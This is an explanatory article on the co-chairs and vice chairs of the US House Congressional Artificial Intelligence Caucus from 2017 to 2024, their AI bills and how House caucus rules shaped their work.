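# Leadership of the Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, 2017 to 2024

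## What the caucus is and who led it in each Congress

The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus is a bipartisan group of US House members that informs lawmakers about artificial intelligence, mainly by bringing members and their staff together with experts from universities, government and companies. It began in 2017, and its first co-chairs were John Delaney, a Maryland Democrat, and Pete Olson, a Texas Republican. Jerry McNerney, a California Democrat, succeeded Delaney and served first with Olson and later with Anthony Gonzalez, an Ohio Republican. Anna Eshoo, a California Democrat, and Michael McCaul, a Texas Republican, led the caucus in 2023 and 2024, with Don Beyer and Jay Obernolte as vice chairs. The Senate has a separate AI caucus, formed in 2019, with its own leaders.

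The Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus has two broad stated aims, to inform policymakers about the technological, economic and social effects of AI and to help Americans get the most out of it. These aims appeared on a caucus page on Olson's House website, archived in December 2018, and the caucus has kept the same text on its present website under different chairs. The text does not commit the caucus to a bill, an agency or a position on regulation, so each pair of co-chairs had considerable freedom to decide what the caucus would do.

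### What a House caucus can and cannot do

The AI Caucus is one of several hundred voluntary groups that members of Congress form around a subject, a region or an industry. The word "caucus" also refers to the party caucuses, which are official bodies of House Democrats or House Republicans. *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs) and Informal Member Groups* (Eckman 2023), a report from the nonpartisan Congressional Research Service, describes the House rules for the voluntary groups and the arguments for and against them.

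In the House, such a group can register as a Congressional Member Organization (CMO). To do so, members write to the Committee on House Administration on official letterhead, according to the committee's *Congressional Member And Staff Organizations*. The letter gives the group's name, a statement of purpose, the names of its officers and the contact details of the staff who will work on its issues. At least one officer must be a member of the House. If the committee approves, it adds the group to a public list, and these dated lists make up the House register. Registration lasts for one Congress, the numbered two-year term that begins after each general election for the House, so a caucus must register again in each Congress to keep its status. The 115th Congress covered 2017 and 2018, and the 118th covered 2023 and 2024.

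Registration brings modest benefits. According to Eckman, a CMO may request internal House mail, a page on the House intranet and a postbox. Its members may have their own office staff help with its legislative work, and may discuss that work in official communications and on a section of their official websites. The restrictions are heavier. A CMO has no legal identity and no employees. It cannot have office space, a separate website or free official mail, or use official funds for stationery. Members may not spend their office allowances on the group as an independent entity. Neither they nor the group may accept money, goods or services from private individuals or organizations to support it, although members may use their own money.

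These limits date from 1995, when the House abolished Legislative Service Organizations and created CMOs in their place. The House had registered some groups in the older category since 1979, and member groups had greater access to House resources during that period. Members kept forming groups despite the loss of resources. Eckman counts 105 CMOs in the 107th Congress (2001–2002) and 408 in the 117th (2021–2022).

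Since 2015 the House has made one exception to the rule on staff, for caucuses that qualify as "eligible" CMOs. Members can assign office staff to work for these caucuses and can move the money for those employees' salaries and expenses into a dedicated House account, which the caucus administers. To qualify in the 118th Congress, a group needed to have been a CMO in the previous Congress, with shared employees from at least 30 members' offices. It also had to register again, name a single House member as administrator and have at least three House employees assigned to its work. Only 11 of the 408 CMOs in the 117th Congress had this status.

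The Committee on House Administration's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2023), the register of 2 March 2023, lists only two co-chairs for the AI Caucus and one aide in each of their offices. The register does not record everyone who helped, but its other entries suggest that these aides had to divide their time among several groups. McCaul's aide for the AI Caucus was also the contact for the Cybersecurity Caucus, which McCaul also co-chaired. The committee's *118th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2024) lists the same aide as McCaul's contact for the Ahmadiyya Muslim Caucus in September 2024. The AI Caucus's vice chairs also led other groups. In March 2023 Obernolte co-chaired the caucuses on advanced air mobility and on cement, and Beyer co-chaired those on the Appalachian Trail and on urban regional studies.

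A caucus also has no formal part in making law. When a member introduces a bill, it goes to one or more committees, which can hold hearings, amend the text and report the bill to the full House. A caucus does not receive or report bills. According to Eckman, it can hold briefings, invite outside speakers, draw attention to a subject, develop legislative strategy and give members a place to settle differences between committees or parties. It can also help coordinate work on subjects where committee jurisdiction is unclear or fragmented. AI is a fair example, since it touches research funding, commerce, defense and the courts, which fall to different committees.

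Eckman also collects the arguments of critics, who say there are now so many caucuses that each one means little. They also say caucuses compete with committees and party leaders, further fragment policymaking and may win special interests more attention than they deserve. Some see an apparent conflict of interest when a member has formal legislative duties in the field that the caucus promotes. The complaint about numbers has some force here. The March 2023 register lists the AI Caucus between the Apprenticeship Caucus and the Automotive Performance and Motorsports Caucus, and it also includes caucuses for bourbon, cigars and chicken. Registration alone is therefore weak evidence that a caucus mattered. The complaint about competition is harder to apply to a group with no budget and no control over bills, unless its officers had influence from another source.

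### Why the leadership is personal and temporary

The officers of a caucus are the people named in its registration letter. If a co-chair leaves the House, the post stays empty until the remaining officers find someone willing to take it. The House does not vote on their choice, whereas it elects standing committee members and fills committee vacancies by resolution. The caucus also loses the departing co-chair's staff, because they worked for the member rather than the caucus.

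Six people co-chaired the AI Caucus between 2017 and 2024, and all of them except McCaul left the House at the end of their last Congress as co-chair. The caucus therefore had to replace at least one co-chair at the start of every new Congress, when it also had to register again.

The AI Caucus's web page has moved with its leadership because a CMO is not allowed to have its own website. The page was on Olson's site in 2018, and its current address contains Beyer's name. The caucus kept its mission statement through these moves, but contacts, unfinished projects and knowledge of who in the House cares about AI are harder to hand over, particularly when both co-chairs leave at once, as McNerney and Gonzalez did in January 2023.

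In *Congressional AI Caucus Co-Chairs Announce Vice Chairs and New Core Initiative*, the caucus named Eshoo and McCaul as vice chairs under McNerney and Gonzalez. Both became co-chairs when McNerney and Gonzalez left. The CMO rules give vice chairs no standing and provide no line of succession, but in this case the post served as one.

### The leaders, 2017 to 2024

The register is the best source for the co-chairs because it is official and dated. However, its lists for the 118th Congress have a heading only for chairs and co-chairs, and each caucus keeps its own list of members. The absence of Beyer and Obernolte from the AI Caucus entry is therefore not evidence against the caucus's own announcement that they were vice chairs. For the 116th Congress, the source is *Congressional Member Organizations*, a House list archived on 9 December 2020, a few weeks before that Congress ended.

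| Congress | Co-chairs | Vice chairs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 115th (2017–2018) | John Delaney (Democrat, Maryland); Pete Olson (Republican, Texas) | – | For Olson: Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, page on Olson's House website, archived 24 December 2018 |
| 116th (2019–2020) | Jerry McNerney (Democrat, California); Pete Olson (Republican, Texas) | – | *Congressional Member Organizations*, archived 9 December 2020 |
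| 117th (2021–2022) | Jerry McNerney (Democrat, California); Anthony Gonzalez (Republican, Ohio) | Anna Eshoo (Democrat, California); Michael McCaul (Republican, Texas) | Congressional Artificial Intelligence Caucus, announcement of the vice chairs |
| 118th (2023–2024) | Anna Eshoo (Democrat, California); Michael McCaul (Republican, Texas) | Don Beyer (Democrat, Virginia); Jay Obernolte (Republican, California) | Co-chairs: Committee on House Administration, 2 March 2023, and Committee on House Administration, 18 September 2024. Vice chairs: the caucus's own announcement |

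A dash means that the source names no vice chair. The evidence for the 115th Congress is indirect. The location of the caucus's page is consistent with Olson being co-chair, but it isn't evidence for or against Delaney's role.

For the 117th Congress, the 2021 lists do not show when Gonzalez took over from Olson. He should appear in the register beside McNerney at some point in 2021 or 2022, and the date of that first entry would show when the change happened. The Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2021), in its versions of 22 March, 27 April, 19 May, 1 June and 18 August, lists no AI caucus, either under its own name or among the groups whose names begin with "Congressional".

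A later copy of the Committee on House Administration's *Congressional Member Organizations*, archived on 19 September 2022, has no entry for the AI Caucus either, but most of it seems to date from the summer of 2021. It still lists Don Young of Alaska, who died in March 2022, and it lacks the Apprenticeship Caucus, which the committee had added by August 2021. It therefore cannot show whether the AI Caucus was registered when the copy was archived.

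The gap may mean that the caucus registered late or that it continued for a time without registering. Other groups registered late, including the NextGen 9-1-1 Caucus, which Eshoo co-chaired and which is missing from the list of 1 June 2021 but appears on the list of 18 August. House members are also free to run unregistered groups, and Eckman notes that some of these operate much as CMOs do. Late registration seems more likely, given how many groups joined the list during 2021, but neither explanation gives a date for Gonzalez.

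Gonzalez was certainly co-chair, because the announcement of the vice chairs calls him that. Olson was still in the register in December 2020 and left the House in January 2021, while McNerney and Gonzalez served until January 2023. Gonzalez was therefore co-chair in the 117th Congress, though the month he began is uncertain.

The gap also helps explain why short accounts of the caucus often leave out Gonzalez. Someone working from the December 2020 and March 2023 lists would find Olson in the first and McCaul in the second, and would have no reason to suspect that another Republican came between them.

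### Caucus work, officers' bills and decisions made elsewhere

AI policy work in the House is easy to misattribute because the same few people hold several roles. The AI Caucus acted as a body when it held a briefing or organized a forum. For example, AI Across America, which the caucus announced together with its new vice chairs, was a planned series of forums with SeedAI, a nonprofit policy organization, to help communities across the country gain access to AI education, training and research. Such work informs people and connects them with one another, and any effect on legislation comes later, through the actions of others.

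Only a member can introduce a bill in the House, and the sponsor is personally responsible for it. A co-chair may mention the caucus in a press release about a bill, and fellow officers may cosponsor it, but the bill remains the work of those members. The CMO rules do not require the rest of the caucus to support it. Many AI bills from caucus officers are therefore evidence of what those officers wanted. Showing that the caucus influenced the bills would require more evidence, such as a briefing that led to a proposal or a forum that changed a bill's text.

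Once a bill is introduced, committees decide whether to take it up, and the majority's leaders largely control whether it reaches the floor. Party leaders can also set up their own bodies. In February 2024 they created the House AI Task Force. Speaker Mike Johnson and Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries each chose 12 members, FedScoop reported. The members included Obernolte and Eshoo, who were officers of the AI Caucus at the time but sat on the task force because their party leaders had appointed them. The task force's work was separate from that of the caucus.

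## John Delaney and Pete Olson, 2017 to 2018

John Delaney launched the AI Caucus on 24 May 2017, with Pete Olson as its Republican co-chair. The caucus's press release, *Delaney Launches Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence (AI) Caucus for 115th Congress*, lists seven members: Delaney, Olson, Jared Polis of Colorado, Derek Kilmer of Washington, Anna Eshoo of California, André Carson of Indiana and Debbie Dingell of Michigan. Olson was the only Republican among the seven, so the caucus was at first bipartisan mainly in its leadership.

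### The founding date: 2015 or 2017

Most accounts date the caucus to 2017. Nextgov reported in June 2017 (*Congressional AI Caucus Wants to Separate Fact From Fiction*) that Delaney and Olson had founded it in May, and NPR (2017) gave the same month. According to the launch release, however, Delaney "first founded" the caucus in 2015.

The House register supports the earlier date. The Committee on House Administration's *114th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2015), dated 30 June 2015, already lists an AI caucus with Delaney as its only chair, and the committee's list of 18 July 2016 has the same entry. Its *115th Congress Congressional Member Organizations (CMOs)* (2017), dated 3 February 2017, a month into the new Congress, omits the caucus, evidently because Delaney had not yet renewed its registration.

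The May 2017 launch therefore revived the earlier group under the same name and added a second officer from the other party. It is much less certain whether the earlier group did anything. The 2015 and 2016 entries list only one member and one aide. The launch release mentions no event or member from those years, and Nextgov described the June 2017 briefing as the caucus's first. On this evidence, the caucus was registered in 2015 and became a working, bipartisan group in 2017.

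### Education first

Olson quoted the caucus's motto, "Educate then Legislate", at the end of the 115th Congress in the caucus press release *Olson Thanks Delaney For His Leadership*. Delaney had described the same order of work in June 2017, on the day of the first briefing. He told reporters that the first task was to educate other members and that it was too early to consider many legislative options, The Hill reported in *Lawmakers prepare for forthcoming effects of AI on the economy*.

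IBM hosted that briefing on 28 June 2017. David Kenny, who ran IBM's Watson AI products, attended and then spoke to reporters with Delaney. So did Dean Garfield, president of the Information Technology Industry Council (ITI), a trade association whose members included Google, Facebook and Apple. All three played down the fear that AI would put large numbers of people out of work.

Delaney wanted lawmakers to base their view of AI on facts rather than films. He said the term made his colleagues think of *The Terminator* and the singularity, a hypothetical point at which machine intelligence is beyond human control. He instead expected AI to advance in millions of smaller steps, and wanted industry and government to discuss unemployment and the ethics of algorithmic decisions along the way.

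Delaney compared AI's effect on jobs with that of globalization. The Hill reported his view that globalization had done more good than harm and that AI would do the same. Nextgov also reported his reservation that globalization had not been positive for everyone, and that the government could have done more for people it should have known would lose by it. He called this a failure of public policy and did not want Congress to repeat it. On this reasoning, the government should help people who lose out because of AI even if the optimists are right about the total number of jobs.

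Delaney was trying to keep the choice of remedy open. He mentioned a tax on automation as a possible source of revenue, but thought it more realistic in the short term to support wages for work that society needs and the market pays poorly. IBM had taken a firm position before the first briefing. In an open letter to Congress, Kenny had dismissed both a robot tax and a universal basic income. Kenny thought the real problem was a shortage of workers with the skills to use AI, and that the answer was an education system that put skills before degrees.

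Delaney and Kenny were closer on transparency. Delaney said Congress might have to legislate if companies did not do enough to explain their algorithms. Kenny agreed that people had a right to know how an AI system reached a decision, and said IBM had built Watson so that it could always show this.

### Where the co-chairs differed

Robert Siegel interviewed Delaney and Olson together for NPR in October 2017 and asked about warnings such as Elon Musk's. Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, had said in July that AI was a fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization.

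Olson said Musk was playing on people's fear of change, and he rejected the idea that AI could take over the world: "That won't happen." Delaney, more cautious, could imagine drones with AI killing 10,000 people in 30 seconds, but he expected a thousand opportunities to intervene before that happened, through programming, transparency and rules that government and companies would make together. His view holds only if people use those opportunities, some of which would fall to Congress.

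They differed in the same way on practical policy. On liability for accidents with self-driving cars, Olson said that education would solve the problem and that lawsuits would settle the occasional mistake. He stressed that the cars would save lives and give elderly and disabled people mobility. Delaney wanted federal departments to report on what they expected over the next 5, 10 and 25 years, with the Treasury covering financial markets, the Department of Defense covering weapons and the Department of Labor covering employment.

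The difference between Olson and Delaney was one of emphasis. Olson named safety, cybersecurity and ethics among the issues that AI raised, while Delaney expected innovation to create more jobs than it destroyed, as it had in the past. They were working on the same bill, which Delaney described in the interview as the caucus's specific piece of legislation.

### The FUTURE of AI Act

Delaney introduced the bill, H.R. 4625, on 12 December 2017. The "FUTURE" in the U.S. Congress's *FUTURE of Artificial Intelligence Act of 2017* (2017) stands for "Fundamentally Understanding The Usability and Realistic Evolution". Olson and five Democrats were the original cosponsors. They included none of the other five members the caucus had named in May, which suggests the bill was the co-chairs' project rather than the caucus's. Senators Maria Cantwell, Todd Young and Ed Markey introduced a companion bill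 the same day.

The bill would have required the Secretary of Commerce to set up a federal advisory committee on AI. The Secretary would have appointed its 19 voting members, with advice from the senior members of both parties on the commerce committees of the House and Senate:

| Background | Voting members | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Universities and research | 5 | – |
| Private industry | 6 | At least one from a small business |
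| Civil society | 6 | At least two from civil liberties or civil rights groups |
| Labor organizations | 2 | – |

Eight federal bodies would have sent nonvoting members, including the Departments of Labor, Justice, Education and Transportation and the National Science Foundation (NSF). Delaney had told NPR he wanted forecasts from three departments, but two of them, the Treasury and the Department of Defense, were not on the list, although the Secretary could have added them.

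The committee's questions followed Delaney's concerns closely. It would have studied whether AI would displace or create jobs, how to get the most from any gains, and how the benefits could reach people of every social and economic class. Other questions dealt with:

- investment and competitiveness;
- bias, including the choice of training data, diversity among developers and the places where systems are used;
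- privacy, and whether existing laws on data needed modernizing;
- whether the technology would outpace consumer protection law;
- ethical standards for developing and using AI;
- the government's own use of AI.

The committee would also have advised on legal responsibility when an AI system breaks the law, and on AI in rural communities.

Although the caucus wanted to move the conversation away from science fiction, its bill called for the committee to advise on artificial general intelligence as well as on narrow systems, such as those that translate or play games. The bill defined general intelligence as a "notional future" system at least as advanced as a person across cognitive, emotional and social behavior. Its list of questions for the committee did not include whether such a system would be dangerous or how anyone would control it. The list also left out weapons, though the committee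 could add them under a clause for other matters.

The committee would have had 540 days from enactment to report to the Secretary and to Congress, and the Secretary would have had another 90 days to send Congress recommendations. Even if the bill had become law on the day Delaney introduced it, the report would not have been due until June 2019, in the next Congress. The committee could have held hearings and made recommendations but would have had no power to regulate.

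The House text required the Department of Commerce to set up a committee and respond to a report. Supporters sometimes described the bill as doing more. According to the Office of Senator Maria Cantwell's *Cantwell, Bipartisan Colleagues Introduce Bill to Further Understand and Promote Development* (2017), it put the department in charge of leading government policy on AI, but the House text contains no such provision.

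### Criticism of the caucus

Nextgov opened its report on the caucus's first briefing by remarking that a caucus with no clear legislative agenda was rare. The FUTURE of AI Act partly addressed this within six months, but it was a bill for further study.

The founders had a reasonable case for educating members before legislating. Delaney argued that lawmakers could either be caught unprepared or try to anticipate how AI would change the economy, and that anticipating it meant listening to experts first. A commentary that the caucus reposted on its *In The News* page described Congress as largely uninformed about the future of AI and its likely consequences. Rules written without that knowledge could easily have addressed the wrong problems. But "educate then legislate" doesn't specify when members know enough to act, and companies keep releasing products in the meantime.

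A second concern was that the caucus relied on outsiders for expertise, and the outsiders at the first briefing were a company that sold AI and a trade association for other large developers. Garfield offered ITI's help in educating Congress. The caucus also heard from others. Its *Videos* page includes an online discussion from October 2017 with Suchi Saria, a computer scientist at Johns Hopkins University, and Sebastian Thrun, a former Stanford professor, although Thrun had also founded the Google X laboratory.

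Cheryl Chumley made a harsher accusation in an opinion column for The Washington Times (2018), arguing that caucus members were in a position to push policy that would "fill their own pockets" and citing campaign finance figures from the website OpenSecrets. Kilmer had received $19,200 from Microsoft and $10,500 from Boeing in 2017 and 2018, and Dingell $15,200 from Boeing. Polis had received $73,250 since 2007 from Foundry Group, a venture capital firm that invested in AI companies. For Delaney, Chumley gave a career total of $70,600 from JPMorgan Chase, a bank that was expanding its use of AI.

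These figures are weak evidence of a conflict of interest over AI, because Boeing and JPMorgan have many other interests in Washington and the totals for Polis and Delaney include years before the caucus existed. The column has no figures for Olson. Chumley's one example of suspect policy was the FUTURE of AI Act, but industry would have held only 6 of the 19 votes on the committee the bill would have created.

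The bill contained a clause that supported this criticism better, but Chumley did not mention it. The clause allowed the advisory committee to solicit donations from private persons and organizations, and to use them for up to half of its spending in any year. Companies with a stake in the committee's advice could therefore have helped fund it. The bill did not exclude such donors or require that their names be published.

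### The bill's fate and its return in 2020

H.R. 4625 went to six House committees, with Energy and Commerce in the lead. According to ProPublica's *H.R.4625*, it reached a subcommittee on digital commerce three days after its introduction and, in the last major action, a subcommittee on research and technology on 22 May 2018. By then it had eight cosponsors, six Democrats and two Republicans. LegiScan's *Bill Text* (2017) shows that the Senate companion did not get past its committee either. The opinion piece *AI legislation languishes* urged Congress to pass the bill to shrink its own "knowledge deficit".

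In 2018, in Bloomberg Law's *Tech on the Hill with Rep. John Delaney*, Delaney called it a huge problem that the United States had no national AI strategy while Japan, China and Canada did. He also spoke of military rivals and of AI that could read children's emotions and help advertisers manipulate them. A self-driving Uber vehicle had recently killed a pedestrian, and the use of Facebook's algorithms to spread foreign election propaganda had become a public controversy. Delaney conceded that Congress was "a little late" but thought the strength of American companies would help the government catch up.

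The bill died with the 115th Congress, and Delaney left the House. Olson revived it on 9 July 2020 with Jerry McNerney, who had succeeded Delaney as co-chair. The new bill, H.R. 7559, kept the title and the idea of an advisory committee but placed the committee elsewhere in the government. Its official purpose, according to LegiScan's *US HB7559*, was to have the director of the NSF set up the committee, in consultation with the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, to advise the President. Under the 2017 bill, the Secretary of Commerce would have appointed the members and received their advice.

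The change probably simplified the bill's path through the House, since H.R. 7559 went only to the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology, which oversees the NSF. The committee took no further action on it. The change also made the House bill differ from the new Senate version, S. 3771, which left the advisory committee with the Department of Commerce, according to BillSponsor's *Senate Bill 3771*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2020) strongly supported the Senate version, and on 22 July 2020 the Senate commerce committee ordered it reported favorably with an amendment, but the full Senate never voted on it.

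H.R. 7559 also competed with a bill that its own sponsors supported. In March 2020, Olson and McNerney had been original cosponsors of the much broader H.R. 6216, *To establish the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative* (2020). The House Science Committee's text of that bill also included a National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, so the House had little need for a separate bill to create one.

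## Jerry McNerney with Pete Olson and Anthony Gonzalez, 2019 to 2022

### From Delaney to McNerney

Olson announced at an Axios event on AI on 13 December 2018 that Jerry McNerney would be the caucus's next Democratic co-chair. Axios (2018) reported the same day that Delaney was stepping down to focus on his presidential campaign. In a caucus statement that day, Olson said he would continue as co-chair in the 116th Congress.

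Delaney declared his candidacy for president on 28 July 2017, two months after launching the caucus, and ruled out running for the House again in 2018, according to Roll Call's *John Delaney Running for President in 2020* (2017). He served out his term, which ended on 3 January 2019, so he was a presidential candidate for most of his time as co-chair, including the day he introduced the FUTURE of AI Act. He gave up his seat because of the campaign, and without a seat he could hardly go on leading a group of House members.

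McNerney had a more technical background than most of his colleagues. He held a doctorate in mathematics, had worked as a contractor for Sandia National Laboratories and as a senior engineer at a wind turbine company, and had run a startup that made turbines, according to Roll Call's *Langevin, McNerney join Democrats heading for exit* (2022). Democrats won the House in November 2018, so from January 2019 McNerney's party controlled the committees and the floor, a political advantage Delaney had lacked.

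### The caucus under McNerney and Olson

MeriTalk reported that the caucus had 24 members by September 2019, compared with the seven it named at its launch. McNerney told a government technology conference that House caucus meetings were usually lightly attended, but that the AI Caucus drew about 15 members on average and that staff packed the room even on days when most people were leaving Washington for their districts. The attendance figure, in GovernmentCIO Media & Research's *AI Caucus Co-Chairs*, is McNerney's own estimate, and he had an interest in making the caucus sound popular. If it is roughly right, turnout was high for a group of this size.

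People came partly because they feared for jobs. Olson told the same audience that fear had to be controlled, and cited computer hardware companies that had moved into software and services as evidence that business adapts. McNerney expected AI to replace parts of jobs and create new opportunities, but he was more willing than Olson to say that government should manage the change. He called for guardrails against job losses and bias in an interview with the podcast Resoundingly Human (2020).

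The caucus kept its motto, "Educate then legislate", but the topics of that education changed. By October 2020 it had held at least four meetings with industry on subjects such as bias and the security of personal information, according to FedScoop's *AI Caucus could help generate support for much-needed legislation*. It was also working with congressional committees and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards, on a shared vocabulary for AI.

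McNerney involved NIST because, he said, Congress should find out what agencies could do before writing a bill. He wanted to know whether NIST could set data standards that would expose the biases in a dataset and run a program to test algorithms for particular biases. A legal duty to reduce bias is hard to enforce unless someone can define and measure the bias, so agreeing on terms was a sensible place to start. It is unclear whether the work produced a finished glossary.

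The co-chairs agreed that bias and data security were important but differed on what government should do about them. At a Politico event in September 2019, McNerney said "we need to put standards out there", while Olson wanted a "soft, soft touch with regulation" and more trust in the private sector. Olson put more emphasis on funding than McNerney did. He estimated that China might be outspending the United States on AI by four to one and said the immediate job was to get more funding, but he declined to endorse any particular spending bill. Both men also wanted federal agencies to coordinate their AI projects. ExecutiveGov's *House Lawmakers Call for Increased AI Collaboration Between Agencies* reported that Olson's main concern was duplication.

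Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who spoke separately at the Politico event, said that seven House committees shared responsibility for technology, so none was in charge of AI. The caucus could not solve this problem. Foster proposed creating a single technology committee and reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which had given Congress its own technical analysis until 1995. McNerney also wanted Congress to have a group of technical experts, but he thought that bringing back the old office would not be enough. The caucus could introduce members to experts, but it had no staff to do such analysis itself.

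The caucus published little about its work. In November 2020 the top item on its news page was still Olson's farewell to Delaney from almost two years earlier. The co-chairs' conference remarks are therefore the main evidence of what the caucus did in this period, though they show its priorities better than its results.

### The AI in Government Act

McNerney's main AI bill, the AI in Government Act (H.R. 2575), concerned the government's own use of the technology. He introduced it on 8 May 2019 with Mark Meadows, a North Carolina Republican. Senator Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, introduced a companion bill, S. 1363, the same day with Senators Rob Portman, Cory Gardner and Kamala Harris.

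Senators had introduced a first version of the proposal in 2018, according to FedScoop, before McNerney became co-chair. The proposal therefore did not originate in the caucus meetings he led, though they may have helped him argue for it. In a floor speech in the Congressional Record's *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), McNerney said that as co-chair he had heard how agencies were adopting AI, and he named seven, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Defense. Olson did not cosponsor the bill. LegiScan's *AI in Government Act of 2020* lists only McNerney and Meadows, although Olson joined McNerney in October 2020 at an event where McNerney promoted the bill.

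The bill's supporters included Microsoft, Facebook, several trade groups and the Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil liberties group, according to McNerney and Meadows's press release, kept in Vote Smart's *Reps. McNerney and Meadows Introduce Legislation to Advance Federal Government's AI Adoption* (2019). The center hoped that careful use of AI by federal agencies would set an example for others.

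The bill changed considerably before it became law. Bill Sponsor's *AI in Government Act of 2020* gives the May 2019 text, and *AI in Government Act of 2020* (2020), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws and policies, gives the enacted text.

| Subject | Introduced, May 2019 | Enacted, December 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Center of Excellence in the General Services Administration (GSA) | An office to advise agencies, study legal and ethical questions and report to Congress every year | A program to advise agencies and help them adopt AI, with no duty to study ethics or report every year |
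| Advisory board | 17 members, 8 of them from industry, universities and public interest groups | None |
| Agency plans for AI | Updated every year, with public hearings and online comments | Renewed when the central guidance changes, with public comment only on the draft guidance |
| Federal AI jobs | Skills identified and a job category created or updated within 180 days | The same within 18 months, with staffing forecasts for two and five years |

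These changes removed much of the outside scrutiny in McNerney's original plan, which included an advisory board with two seats reserved for groups concerned with privacy, civil liberties and civil rights. The version the House passed already lacked the board, although FedScoop still included it in a summary of the bill a month later.

The remaining safeguards depend on a memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies. The law gave OMB 180 days to publish a draft for comment and 270 days to issue the final version, due in September 2021. The memorandum had to cover the purchase and use of AI, ways to remove barriers while protecting civil rights, and methods for finding and reducing discriminatory effects, including identifying the data behind an algorithm. Each agency would then have 180 days to publish either a plan for following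 the memorandum or a statement that it did not use AI and did not expect to. OMB must update the guidance every two years for ten years.

In July 2019, McNerney said at a Politico event that he expected committee hearings that September, MeriTalk reported. The oversight committee instead took up the bill on 19 December 2019. The House passed it on 14 September 2020 under suspension of the rules, a procedure for bills with broad support that limits debate to 40 minutes and requires a two-thirds majority. Members voted by voice, so there is no record of how each one voted.

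Michael Cloud, the Texas Republican who spoke for his party in the debate, argued for the bill's controls as well as its benefits. He said President Trump's executive order of February 2019 had promoted AI but had not set rules to hold agencies accountable for using it. He also cited a Deloitte estimate that automation could save the government up to $41 billion a year. The Congressional Budget Office estimated that the Senate version of the bill would cost around $2 million a year, according to the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *AI in Government Act of 2019* (2020).

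The Senate homeland security committee approved the companion bill on 6 November 2019, but the full Senate never passed either bill on its own. GovernmentCIO Media & Research incorrectly reported that the companion had passed the Senate. Congress instead put the text into the Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2021, a large spending law enacted on 27 December 2020. LegiScan therefore lists H.R. 2575 as having "died in chamber", which is correct for the bill but misleading about the policy, because the enacted wording is almost identical to what the House had passed.

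The proposal may have had an effect before it became law. GSA set up an AI Center of Excellence in October 2019, which the Senate committee's report described as a response to the legislation. But a White House summit the previous month had also favored such centers, so the bill was probably not the only cause. The law gave the existing center a firmer legal basis, but only temporarily, because the provision was due to expire after five years, in December 2025.

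OMB seems to have taken longer to issue its memorandum. A later law, in the notes published by govinfo, requires OMB to consider additional principles "when developing the guidance" under McNerney's act, which suggests that OMB had not yet issued the guidance when Congress wrote the later law.

### The National AI Initiative Act

The co-chairs had a smaller part in the other major AI law of the 116th Congress, the broader National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act (H.R. 6216). Eddie Bernice Johnson, the Democratic chair of the House Science Committee, and Frank Lucas, its senior Republican, led the work on the bill. They introduced it in March 2020 with McNerney, Olson, Dan Lipinski of Illinois and Randy Weber of Texas.

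The bill aimed to speed up and coordinate federal investment in AI and to encourage partnerships with industry in research, standards and education. In a statement from House Science Committee Republicans (2020), Johnson thanked Lucas for joining her in developing the bill and the stakeholders who had advised them, but did not mention the caucus. Olson and McNerney's names show that the caucus leaders supported the bill, and it matched their calls for more money and better coordination, but this is not evidence that they shaped its text.

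Like the AI in Government Act, the bill became law as part of a larger one. Congress included it in the annual defense policy law for fiscal year 2021, which it passed in December 2020. *Artificial Intelligence*, a Congressional Research Service report (Harris, 2021), lists it and the AI in Government Act among at least four laws of the 116th Congress that dealt with AI. The co-chairs' own joint bill, the revived FUTURE of AI Act, did not get out of committee.

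The caucus wanted a shared vocabulary for AI, but the two laws, which Congress passed within weeks of each other, also defined the term differently. The AI in Government Act took its definition from a 2018 defense law, the first federal statute to define AI. That definition is built around four possible goals for AI systems: to think like humans, act like humans, think rationally or act rationally. The National AI Initiative Act defined AI as a machine-based system that pursues objectives set by humans by making predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. An agency might have to use the first definition when planning its own AI systems and the second when taking part in the national initiative.

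### From Olson to Gonzalez

Olson did not run for re-election in 2020. On 23 October, at a virtual conference of the Institute for Security and Technology, he said he wanted the leadership to stay bipartisan and had identified several Republicans who could take over. He did not name them, but promised that some would be a surprise. Anthony Gonzalez succeeded him as co-chair during the 117th Congress, though the exact date is uncertain.

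Gonzalez represented a district in the Cleveland area and was in his second term. He had played American football as a wide receiver for the Indianapolis Colts and had an MBA from Stanford. He was a natural choice because he had already worked on AI for more than a year.

In late 2019 Gonzalez introduced H.R. 4355, a bill directing the National Science Foundation to support research into deepfakes, which are realistic images, audio or video forged with AI. The House passed it by voice vote on 9 December 2019, according to Future Caucus (2020). Congress later enacted the IOGAN Act on the same subject. The act supported research on generative adversarial networks, then the main technique for making deepfakes. In 2020 Gonzalez also joined Anna Eshoo on a bill for a task force to plan a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), a shared supply of computing power, data and tools for researchers.

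Gonzalez shared McNerney's interest in using NIST. On 12 December 2019, he and Darren Soto, a Florida Democrat, wrote to the agency asking for a voluntary framework to guide the use of AI, according to Future Caucus' *Artificial Intelligence* (2019). They wanted it to cover ethics, effects on society and ways to reduce harm. A voluntary framework may have been a compromise between the standards McNerney had called for and the light touch Olson preferred.

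### Vice chairs and AI Across America

McNerney and Gonzalez added Eshoo and Michael McCaul as vice chairs and, in the same announcement, launched AI Across America with the nonprofit SeedAI. They probably made the announcement between autumn 2021 and the end of May 2022. SeedAI's founder, Austin Carson, said in an October 2022 talk, Quorum's *Building AI Across America* (2022), that he had started the organization about a year earlier, and the project held its first event on 2 June 2022.

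The officers argued that the United States could not compete abroad unless communities throughout the country could take part in AI. The forums were meant to bring together experts from different fields, regions and social backgrounds so the caucus could learn which local efforts worked and which could be copied elsewhere. The caucus said that after an exploratory period its officers would announce lines of work and "potential outputs for this Congress", which ended in January 2023.

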